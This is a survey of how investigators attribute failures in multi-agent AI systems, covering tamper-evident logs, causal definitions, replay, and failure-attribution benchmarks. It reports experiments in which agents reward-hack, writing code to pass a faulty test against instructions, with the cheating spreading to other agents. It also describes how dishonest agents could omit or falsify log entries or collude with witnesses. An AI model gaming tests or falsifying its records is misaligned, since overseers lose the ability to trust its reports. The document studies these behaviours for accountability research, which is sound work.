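A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short string computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same string. In *aiAuthZ*, each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which is computed from the sequence number, the previous hash and the row's main contents. If somebody changes or deletes a row, the hashes no longer match, and a checking program reports where the chain first breaks.

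Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recompute every hash. To guard against this, the operator can regularly store the latest hash somewhere outside its control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing these hashes on a blockchain and notes that timestamping services or public append-only logs can serve a similar purpose, though each requires trusting different parties. The stored hash proves that the records existed at that time and have not changed since. It does not protect rows added later, so an operator that stores a hash once an hour could still rewrite up to an hour of records.

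Hash chains also allow an operator to delete private data without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* can erase the content of old rows and still verify the chain, because the hashes cover a digest (a hash of the content) rather than the content. The log still records that each decision was made and its outcome. If an investigator finds a copy of the erased content elsewhere, the digest may help confirm that it matches.

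A hash chain cannot show that a record was true or complete when its author wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this for omissions. If an agent performs a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log, the signed entries and stored hashes are the same as if the action had never happened, and they all pass verification. One authentic record of a forbidden action, along with a complete list of the agent's permissions, is enough to refute a claim that the agent kept to the rules. Confirming the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

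Agents can also include one another's hashes in their own chains, so that each message carries a hash of everything in its sender's past. Misra and Kshemkalyani show that dishonest processes can still get around this by agreeing on a false history and computing matching hashes for it. If fewer than half of the processes are dishonest, comparing everyone's version and following the majority can expose invented events, but events that dishonest processes leave out can still go unnoticed.

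### Signed receipts

Records are harder to falsify if the sender and receiver both sign them. For example, when agent A sends agent B a price, A signs the price and B signs a receipt. A's signature prevents B from inventing the message, and the receipt prevents B from denying that it arrived.

However, B may refuse to sign. If A has no receipt, B may be hiding the message, or the message or the receipt may have been lost. A gateway could resolve this by recording the delivery itself. D could also refuse any order that does not include the price signed by A, so that B could no longer leave A out of the payment's history without D noticing. This check protects only the links that the designers anticipated. It would not have connected C's change of the limit to the payment unless D also required a signed limit.

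*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the outside services an agent uses should sign receipts for its actions. The agent never holds the signing keys, so neither it nor its operator can forge a receipt, even with full control of the agent's software. The agent's owner collects the receipts from a log and checks each signature against a register of services. In the purchase, the bank's receipt would prove that D paid, whatever D's own log showed, but not why. If a service issued no receipts, the owner would have no such proof of what the agent did there.

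If an outside company runs B's model, that company could provide a receipt by signing a hash of the context it receives with each model call. The context includes A's message if B's software has put it there. Together with a copy of the text, the signed hash would prove that the price was in the model's context before the model wrote the order. A delivery record shows only that the price reached B's software.

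These defences would expose different falsifications in the purchase:

| Falsification | B's own hash chain, with a hash stored elsewhere | Signed messages and receipts | Gateway log |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leaves A's message out of its log from the start | no | yes, if B signed a receipt | yes |
| B invents a message from A | no | yes, because A's signature is missing | yes |
| B changes its log after the payment | yes, if the stored hash covers the entry | only for messages with signatures or receipts | only for events that the gateway logged |
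| B hides that it got the price through an unrecorded channel | no | no | no |

### Checking logs against one another

A gateway that covers all traffic is hard to arrange when agents belong to different organisations. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, note that usually no single party can then monitor the whole system. Each administrator sees only its own machines, and the organisations may be competitors who do not want to share information.

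Haeberlen and colleagues' *PeerReview* (2007) describes a system for this situation. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and other machines, called its witnesses, regularly inspect the log. Each machine also signs the messages it sends, so if B shows its witnesses a log that omits the order to D, D can prove the log false by producing the signed order.

PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects an honest machine, the system will eventually detect it and link it to a faulty machine with irrefutable evidence. An honest machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. Detection has no deadline, so a machine that has not answered its witnesses may be hiding something, or its answer may still be on the way. How much weight to give such a silence is partly a legal question.

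Dishonest witnesses could cover for a dishonest machine. *PeerReview* makes this harder by assigning witnesses with a hashing rule, so that machines cannot choose their own. But if a dishonest agent could start new agents freely, some of them might become its witnesses. *PeerReview* also checks logs at random, because the work would otherwise grow with the square of the number of machines. If each of 1,200 agents inspected the logs of all the others, every round would take about 1.4 million inspections, compared with 6,000 if each agent had five witnesses.

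Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and a system for distributing data to many recipients. These consist of ordinary programs, and the method requires an honest program to be deterministic, because a witness feeds the logged inputs into a reference copy of the program and compares its outputs with the logged ones. This check can also expose hidden inputs. Suppose B were an ordinary program that copies prices into orders, and its log contained an order for 9,000 but no message with that price. The reference copy would not produce the order, so the witness would detect that the log was false.

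With an AI model, the same mismatch proves much less, because the model might have made up the figure. Witnesses could still check the ordinary software around the model by treating each model output as a logged input, preferably signed by the company that runs the model. They could then verify that B's software sent the order its model wrote. They would need the context of the model call to find out whether the price in that order came from A.

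## From possible influence to actual cause

Even a complete and accurate trace of the purchase does not identify what caused the payment, because it cannot show what D would have done without B's order, C's routine note or C's change to the limit.

### Dependency explosion

An agent's causal past grows with every step, so the number of possible causes rises quickly. If an agent receives 500 messages and takes one step after each, the first message could have influenced all 500 steps, the second 499, and so on, for a total of 125,250 message-step pairs. If each step depended on only three messages, about 1,500 of these pairs, or 1.2%, would be real dependencies. Each message the agent sends also adds the agent's entire causal past up to that point to the receiver's.

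Security investigators have the same problem and call it dependency explosion. They trace an attack with a provenance graph, which records the programs that started one another and the files and connections each program used. According to *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks on company networks, such graphs count every input to a long-running program as a cause of all its later outputs. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes the problem more generally to existing methods' reliance on happens-before relations as the main way to find dependencies.

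These graphs can have over a million edges, while managers of security products want about 10 to 100, as *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports. For one data leak, the system in *SPARSE* (2024) narrowed about 200,000 edges to about 22.

One remedy is to divide a program's work into units and count an input as a cause only of outputs in the same unit. HADES, for example, divides activity by login session. This would be safe for an agent only if its software cleared the context between units. Otherwise, a message from one task could affect the next.

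Other methods look for unusual edges, assuming that every attack involves some. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) gives a counterexample, an attack carried out entirely through ordinary use of Git, a tool for managing code. The paper concludes that existing methods only mitigate the problem. In the purchase, C's change to the limit could have looked just as ordinary.

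### The but-for test

Courts often use the but-for test, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The agents in the purchase follow simple rules, so we can work out the answers:

| Event | What happens instead | What D then does | But-for cause of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, A reads 9,000 | A reads the true price | pays 900 | yes |
| c2, C raises the limit | C leaves it at 1,000 | refuses to pay 9,000 | yes |
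| c1, C sends a note | C sends nothing | pays 9,000 | no |

The test distinguishes between C's two actions, which the happens-before relation could not do. It also shows that an outcome can have several causes, since B's order is a cause too: D would not have paid without it.

In a variation of this case, a second researcher, E, sends B the same wrong price as A. B needs only one price to place its order, so if either message had been missing, B would have used the other. Both messages therefore fail the but-for test, yet the company would have lost nothing if neither researcher had sent a price.

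### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. All versions start from a causal model, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that the model explains. For the purchase with two researchers, let A, E and C equal 1 if A sends the wrong price, E sends it and C raises the limit, and 0 otherwise. The loss L then has the equation

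L = 1 if (A = 1 or E = 1) and C = 1; otherwise L = 0.

Under the 2015 definition, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

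When the set in condition 2 is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so C's change to the limit is still a cause. A's message alone fails condition 2 because, whichever other variables we keep at their actual values, E's message is still in place or the order is unchanged. Removing both messages prevents the loss, so the two messages together are one cause, and each is part of it.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set other variables to values they did not actually have. If we suppose that E sent nothing, A's message passes the but-for test. Under these versions, each message is a separate cause.

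This freedom can also produce too many causes. Halpern describes an election won 17–2. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser are causes of the victory under the older versions, but not under the 2015 version. This makes the 2015 version a better choice for agents that decide by voting.

In other cases, one cause pre-empts a backup. Suppose B uses the first price to arrive, which is A's, and ignores E's. A's price led to the loss, but A's message still fails the but-for test, because B would otherwise have used E's price. To represent this, the model needs two more variables, one for whether B uses A's price and one for whether B uses E's. In the actual run, B did not use E's price. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's message, B has no price to use and D pays nothing, so A's message is a cause. Removing E's message changes nothing, whatever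 we hold fixed, because B used A's price.

| Case | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A sends the price | A | A | A |
| A and E send it, and either is enough | neither | A and E separately | A and E jointly |
| B uses A's price and ignores E's | neither | A | A |

These answers compare what happened with what would have happened if A or E had sent nothing. In the last case, if A had sent the correct price of 900 first, B would have used it, so A's error is a cause even under the but-for test. An investigator should therefore state what would have happened in place of the event.

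Sometimes the trace alone settles such a case. If E's price entered B's context after B wrote the order, no path connects that price to the payment. If both prices were already in the context when B wrote the order, the trace does not show which one B used.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, construct an extreme example from two simulated robot accidents with identical command records. In one, either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm. In the other, a lockout kept the second command from having any effect. Any method that uses only the commands must give the same answer for both accidents, so it will be wrong about one. Du and Chen's method first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and then applies the 2015 definition to the rest, but it needs records of the commands' effects to do so.

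### Objections to the definition

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one. He aims only to show that his is useful.

One objection is that the answer depends on the choice of variables. Without variables that record which price B used, the model of the pre-emption case doesn't distinguish A from E. Halpern shows that adding a variable for how a fire started can turn part of a cause into a full cause, or make it no cause. He considers this an advantage, because the variables reflect what we care about. But if different companies run A and E, each may prefer a model that favours its own agent.

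Another objection is that some of the causes look absurd. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. All versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although the victim would have been in no danger without it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already called such mismatches with intuition a "serious defect" and repaired it by also considering what normally happens.

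Normality matters most for failures to act. The bank could have stopped the payment, as could any employee who happened to look at the account, so each failure to do so is a but-for cause. Du and Chen count a failure to act as a cause only if the agent had a duty to act. In their tests on mathematics problems, three solver agents worked on each problem and a fourth agent had a duty to combine their answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, the causes included both a solver's error and the fourth agent's failure to do its duty, so a method that identifies only one cause would miss one of them.

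A dishonest agent can also turn an innocent one into a cause, so being a cause is not enough to make an agent responsible. Du and Chen describe an agent that issues a harmful command only if it receives a certain message, and otherwise behaves well. The sender of that message then becomes a but-for cause of the harm. In the purchase, B could invent a price whenever A sent it a greeting, and A's greeting would pass the but-for test.

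The number of possible joint causes grows quickly with the number of earlier events. The nine events before the payment form 511 possible sets, and 20 events would form more than a million, so an investigator usually has to choose a few plausible sets to test.

### Replaying agents with one change

We could say what D would have done because we wrote its rules. With a real model, an investigator has to use replay, which means restoring the agents to a state before the event, changing or removing the event, and running them again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that something in an agent's history caused a failure needs this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads a transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

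Agents often behave differently when rerun, even without any deliberate change. *Chronicle* (2026) gives three reasons: the model's output varies, the tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeating a run reproduces its failure, using 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was set to zero. Even so, restarting from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure and then continuing live raised this to 81%, with a larger advantage when there were more recorded steps to reuse. In one replay, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded returned a "too many requests" error.

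They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. So if an investigator removes a message, runs the agents once and gets a different result, chance may well be the reason.

Restoring a saved state may also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 test states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving this position too removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare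 restored copies with the original run, not only with one another.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. In a very small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent the same requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four calls reproduced its text, while all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. Du and Chen add that even one's own server must handle replays one at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers and can change the output.

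After the change, the agents may take steps that were not in the original run. If D asks B a new question, the log has no answer to it, so B has to run live as well. Using only B's recorded messages would also leave out part of the effect because, as *Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes, an agent's action often affects the outcome through other agents' later responses.

But every live step adds randomness. Suppose B notices the wrong price half the time. Any replay that starts before B's order will avoid the loss about half the time, even if the investigator removed only C's idle note. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this by rerunning the agent many times from each step and placing the cause at the latest step where a new decision still changes the failure rate significantly. Shah tested this rule only on artificial examples with known causes. An investigator can also compare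 the changed replays with unchanged ones from the same starting point, since B would notice the price equally often in both.

Deleting a message also shortens the context, which may affect the model, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest using an irrelevant message of the same length as a control. They also distinguish what an agent read from what happened in the world. If the investigator changes the limit in D's context to 1,000 but leaves 10,000 in the file, D may read the file again and pay. This test measures only the effect of what D had read. To measure the full effect of C's change, the investigator has to start before it, with both the file and D's context in their earlier state.

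Replays must not repeat the harm, so D needs a simulated bank instead of the real one. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. If the simulated bank behaves differently from the real one, the replay's results may be wrong.

### The probability that a message was necessary

Because of this randomness, replays usually give failure rates rather than a yes or no. Suppose an investigator runs 80 replays from the same point and randomly chooses 40 of them to include a certain message. With the message, 36 of 40 fail, and without it, 12 of 40 fail. The rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the message raises the failure rate by 0.60. The standard error of this difference is

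√(0.90 × 0.10 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.087,

and adding and subtracting 1.96 times this value gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.77. The message clearly makes failure more likely.

The investigator may still want to know whether a particular failure would have happened without the message. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an event, given that both occurred. We cannot measure it directly, because each run either includes the message or does not. But we can find its limits by treating the two rates as exact and dividing runs into four types:

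| Type of run | Share if the message was necessary as rarely as possible | Share if it was necessary as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| fails with or without the message | 30% | 20% |
| fails only with the message | 60% | 70% |
| fails only without the message | 0% | 10% |
| never fails | 10% | 0% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 90%, the failure rate with the message. The first and third rows add up to 30%, the failure rate without it. The message is necessary only in runs of the second type, so we need the smallest and largest shares this type can have.

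- Runs that fail either way are part of the 30% that fail without the message. They can therefore make up at most 30% of all runs, so at least 90% − 30% = 60% fail only with the message.
- Runs that fail only with the message are part of the 70% that succeed without it, so they make up at most 70%.

We then divide by 90%, because we are asking only about runs that had the message and failed. The probability of necessity lies between 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67 and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. In general, if the failure rate is p with the event and q without it, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

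max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

More replays would make the rates more precise but would not narrow the gap between 0.67 and 0.78. Narrowing it requires a further assumption. If we assume the message never prevents a failure, there are no runs of the third type, and the probability is exactly 0.67.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk of harm, which makes the probability of necessity greater than one half. Here the message triples the risk, but 40 replays in each group are too few to be sure that the true ratio is even 2. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 4.9, and at 1.8 the lower bound on the probability of necessity would be only about 0.46. With about 60 replays in each group and the same rates, the whole interval would lie above 2.

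The bounds also hold only if the investigator chooses at random which replays include the message. In ordinary logs, runs with a warning might fail more often even if the warning had no effect, because agents might send it mostly when a task is already going badly. To apply the result to the original incident, the investigator must also assume that the incident was like a typical failed replay.

### Similar agents without contact

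Two agents can make the same mistake without either influencing the other. Suppose A and E are instances of the same model, and both misread an unusual price format. Their errors are concurrent under happens-before, so neither caused the other. The common cause is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which do not appear in a trace of the purchase. Faulty instructions given to both agents can also be a common cause.

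There is good evidence that models share errors and other tendencies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that evidence about one instance's beliefs usually helps predict the answers of another instance of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of different models on the questions both got wrong, and two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents with the same underlying model may fail together.

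If A also sends E its price before E reports the same one, either A's message or the agents' similarity could explain the match. Social network researchers have long faced this problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observations alone generally cannot separate influence between friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends often share surroundings that affect them both. Agents that share a prompt are in a similar position.

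### Vaid's experiments on cheating

An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the model and instructions the same and changing only what agents see of one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

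When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record of past work without it. Many agents therefore cheated because of a shared prompt rather than because of one another.

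Vaid then tested contact by putting different numbers of accepted cheats in a record of teammates' work:

| Model | Agents who cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | Probability that seeing the cheat was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 0.90 to 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 0.71 to 1 |

The last column gives Tian and Pearl's bounds for Vaid's rates, again treating the rates as exact. Contact strongly increased cheating in all three models. Yet among the Luna agents that saw a cheat and then cheated, more than four in ten would have cheated anyway. An investigator who saw only the trace would find a path from the first cheat to each later one and could easily blame the first cheater for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained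 an accepted cheat, so the effect of contact depends heavily on the model.

Other experiments examined why the record had this effect. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even after the reversal, perhaps because the cheat showed them code that worked. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, 39% compared with 32%. Much of the influence seems to have depended on text that stayed in the context.

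Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. One agent in each network always cheated, and every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid chose the links, so similar agents could not choose each other as neighbours, as people do.

But this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because only the neighbours of the planted cheater had a cheating neighbour by design. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Honest neighbours could also lead an agent to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of those with an empty record did. So the 44% probably includes some cheating that did not spread from a neighbour.

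An investigator can use the same approach on a single incident. To find out whether A's message led E to report the wrong price, the investigator can rerun E many times with the same model and instructions, with and without the message. If E makes the error equally often either way, the message probably had little to do with it. Replacing E's model with a different one can then help show whether the weights caused the error. The weights could still be the cause if the new model makes the same error, because even models with no known connection can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

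## How accurately automated methods name the responsible agent

Before replaying a failed run, an investigator has to decide which events to test. Researchers have built software that helps by reading the record of the run and naming one agent and one step as the source of the failure. On naturally occurring failures, the best methods of 2026 name the right agent in about two thirds of runs. They name the right step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones. However, the agents in these tests took turns rather than acting concurrently, and people often disagree about the right answer.

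### Who&When, the first benchmark

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, and each of these supplied one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which a coordinating agent directs a fixed set of specialists.

The annotators looked for the decisive error in each run, meaning a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones allowed to change. If several steps qualified, they chose the earliest and treated the agent that took that step as responsible. They relied on the logs and their own judgement, without rerunning the agents, and settled disagreements by discussion.

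The best scores at the time were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The methods were simple ones in which a language model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report that random guessing finds the right step in 19.1% of CaptainAgent's runs and 4.2% of Magentic-One's, which are much longer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as chance, scoring 15.9% and 5.2% after reading the whole log.

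Some of the labels are doubtful too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the benchmark's runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, sometimes for more than one reason:

- In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error.
- In five, more than one agent was at fault. In one case, the coordinator told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
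- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear runs and only 7% of the uncertain ones. A method that matched every label would reproduce many debatable choices.

### Following an error through the run

Several newer methods first work out which steps depended on which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have language models do this in five stages:

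1. A model lists the steps that look wrong and gives its reasons.
2. It draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses this graph to propose a decisive error.
4. A second model writes a corrected version of the run. For each step, the software joins the corrected steps up to that point to the original steps after it, and the model predicts the final answer. The step's score is how much closer its correction brings this prediction to the true answer.
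5. Starting from the proposed error, the software follows arrows in both directions to the neighbours with the highest scores, as long as those scores are positive. A model then picks the decisive error from the steps it has reached.

The purchase shows two weaknesses of this design. First, neither the wrong price nor the raised limit was enough to produce the payment by itself, so a strict reading of stage 2 would give neither an arrow to the payment. Second, the scores in stage 4 depend on the order of the log. C's change may get some credit if it comes first, but it gets none if A's error comes first, because correcting that error already produces the right payment of 900.

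Averaged over six language models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of CaptainAgent's runs and 20.7% of Magentic-One's. The best earlier method in the comparison, ECHO, reached 32.3% and 16.7%. DCFA's last two stages raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points across both sets of runs but increased the running time from about 32 seconds to 300.

Liao and colleagues' method, error-propagation modelling (EMFA), starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the steps that supplied information to that step. A model then reads these steps in chronological order and notes where an error enters and where agents pass it on, change it or correct it. This should distinguish A, which introduced the wrong price, from B, which only repeated it.

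EMFA also searches for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Such failures may have no single piece of false information to trace. Without the loop search, step accuracy on CaptainAgent's runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Each search supplies up to two candidates, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

EMFA beat the previous best method, CHIEF, by 3.45 percentage points on Magentic-One's runs and 4.40 on CaptainAgent's. The first gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 58, so it could easily be due to chance.

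*BLADE* applies eight methods using the same model, Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Giving Jev only the dependencies between steps changed its step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points across four sets of runs. BLADE's full method also has Jev check whether agents correctly used the information they received, which added 2.4 to 3.4 points. Dependencies alone were of limited help because an agent can misread a correct message or faithfully pass on a false one, and the recorded dependency is the same in both cases.

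Here are the main results on Who&When, in per cent:

| Method | Language model | Given the correct answer? | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | no | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | no | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Whole log at once | Jev | no | 64.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.1 |
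| DCFA | best of six | yes | not reported | 53.2 | not reported | 24.1 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | no | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| BLADE | Jev | no | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |

EMFA greatly improves GPT-4o's step accuracy, but Jev matches its 50.0% on the short runs just by reading the log. Some of the elaborate methods' gains may therefore come from compensating for a weak model or prompt. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on Magentic-One's runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' guidelines, though they also supplied the correct answers. EMFA did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that its design may suit GPT-4o in particular.

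DCFA, EMFA and BLADE work quite differently, yet each finds the right step in 50% to 54% of the short runs. Uncertain labels may be part of the reason none does better.

### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by putting the errors in themselves. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, did this to test a method that uses no language model. AgentTrace starts at the step where the error shows, follows its graph of sequential, communication and data dependencies back to the earlier steps within a set distance, and ranks them by this score:

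0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

The position score is based on where the step comes in the run and how far it is from the visible error, and the structure score is based on the step's links to other steps. The content score is based on words such as "error" and "maybe". The flow score reflects messages, changes of agent and the agent's role, and the confidence score reflects how sure the agent sounded.

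AgentTrace ranked the planted error first in 94.9% of 550 invented runs of 8 to 15 steps, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run, and GPT-4 took 8.3 seconds.

This result probably reflects how the runs were invented more than how real failures happen. Position alone was enough to find 87.3% of the errors, and the program that generated the runs had put 60% of them in the second or third step. Wang had also chosen the weights by trying them on 50 runs from the same benchmark. He argues that early mistakes matter most in real systems too, because later work builds on them. This seems true of some systems but not others, since failures are concentrated in the early steps of Magentic-One's runs but spread throughout CaptainAgent's.

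The published formula is also hard to reconcile with the result. It averages four measures of a step's position, including its place counted from the start and its place counted from the end. These two add up to the same total for every step, so they cannot help rank the steps. In a simple chain, the other two measures also add up to the same total for every step, so every step gets the same position score.

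*Who&When Pro* (2026) plants errors in more realistic runs. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, introduces one error and lets the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known error, though some might have failed even without the planted error.

Planted errors seem easier to find. *BLADE* reports a step accuracy of 80.9% on 811 Magentic-One runs with planted errors, compared with 31.0% on the same system's natural failures. Length explains part of the difference, since accuracy fell to 56.1% on planted runs with more than seven agent steps. In 636 of the 811 runs, the planted step could also be identified because it was the only one whose text differed from the coordinator's own record of its instructions. *BLADE* removed that record before the test, but a test that included it could produce a high score without any diagnosis.

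### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs mostly contain the agents' outputs without their full inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Its own benchmark contains 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs, tool results and descriptions of the systems. The failures come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent programming system whose parts the benchmark treats as separate components.

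They then removed parts of the record and measured how well GPT-4o did when it could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to the task:

| Record | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step. If D's record shows only a payment of 9,000, the software cannot determine without D's input whether D misread an order for 900 or correctly followed an order for 9,000. Many tracing tools leave out both inputs and outputs by default, so diagnoses based on their traces would probably be even less accurate than those in the last row of the table.

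Early errors are hard to find even in a complete record. A bad plan, for example, may look reasonable until the work based on it fails. In runs of Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues measured a step accuracy of 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third.

### Checking a diagnosis by rerunning

DCFA and EMFA ask a model what would have happened after a correction. Other methods make the correction and rerun the agents. In *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues divide a run into separate attempts and have a model propose a faulty step in each. They then edit the coordinator's plan or instructions at that step and restart the run from there.

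These edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on school mathematics problems with a different system. On the first two sets, the reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed diagnoses and were inconclusive for the rest.

A successful rerun suggests that the edit is a useful repair, but does not show that the edited step was the original mistake. In the purchase, telling B to confirm every price with a second source would have prevented the loss, even if B had followed its original instructions exactly. The rerun might also have succeeded by chance.

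Chen and colleagues also tested a method that selects up to three suspected faulty steps, changes the input at each, and reruns the next three steps instead of finishing the task. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers out of 220. Agent accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

*AgenTracer* (2026) uses replay at an earlier stage to produce labelled failures for training a small model. On Who&When, the trained model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18.18%.

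Few researchers check whether their reruns start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that none of the papers they examined on rerunning methods, including *DoVer*, reports how often a restored run matches the original.

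Software that can run code does much better on the coarser question of whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defective task. The judge described in *Verifying the Verifiers* answers this question for failures in a programming benchmark. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, close to the 0.929 that the annotators reached among themselves. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. Investigators can therefore trust such software more for determining whether the agents or their environment failed than for identifying a particular agent and step.

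### Different definitions name different agents

Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would reverse the failure, while Chen and colleagues label the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Who&When's rule selects the invention, but Chen and colleagues' rule selects the failed check, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Their label therefore depends on a view of the agents' duties.

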